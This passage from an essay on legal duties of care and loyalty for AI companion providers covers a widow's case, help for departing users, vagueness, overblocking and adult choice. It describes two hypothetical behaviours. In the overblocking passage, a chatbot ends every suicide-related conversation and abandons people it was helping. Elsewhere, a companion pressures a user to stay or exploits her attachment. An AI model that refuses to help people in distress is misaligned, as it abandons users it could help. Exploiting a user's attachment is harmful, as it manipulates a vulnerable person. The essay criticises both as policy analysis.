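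The companion in this example never tried to isolate the widow, so a rule modeled on coercive control probably wouldn't help her. Family law also mostly leaves adults alone in relationships that outsiders think are bad for them. But it could make leaving easier for her. Divorce law reflects the idea that ending a relationship takes time and that the stronger party owes the weaker one something. A companion provider could similarly have a duty to give departing users notice, help them with the change and not pressure them to stay. The comparison is limited, because a court must weigh a spouse's own interests, whereas the only other interests here belong to a company.

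### Vagueness, overblocking and adult choice

Companies would object that they can't obey a duty if they find out what it requires only by losing in court. Fraser and colleagues expect this objection, and say that similar pressure led Britain to replace its planned broad duty of care for online platforms with fairly specific rules that protect companies that follow them. They reply that courts already apply general standards such as reasonableness, and that regulators and industry could keep developing guidance together. Drivers and doctors have had a duty of reasonable care for generations, but courts can judge what is reasonable for them by long-established customs, which companion providers lack. The best compromise is probably to publish examples of conduct that breaches the duty, and to treat following the guidance as evidence of care but not as immunity.

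Overblocking is a more serious worry. A family can sue over a conversation that went badly, but hardly anyone sues over a chatbot's refusal to talk. If ending every conversation that mentions suicide would prevent two harmful replies but cut off 98 people whom the chatbot was helping, a company that could be liable only for its replies would still have a reason to end all 100. A well-drafted duty would therefore also count abandoning someone in distress as a possible failure, much as family law covers neglect as well as abuse. That would reduce the incentive to refuse, though a cautious lawyer might still recommend refusing.

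The widow might also object that she prefers her companion to the choir and that the law shouldn't interfere. Her objection would be strong if a duty of loyalty required the company to limit her to an hour a day, but it needn't. The duty could stop the company from exploiting her attachment while leaving her free to talk for as long as she liked. Respecting her choice does make the duty harder to enforce, because someone that attached is unlikely to sue and her sister would have no right to. A regulator would have to find the case in the company's records.
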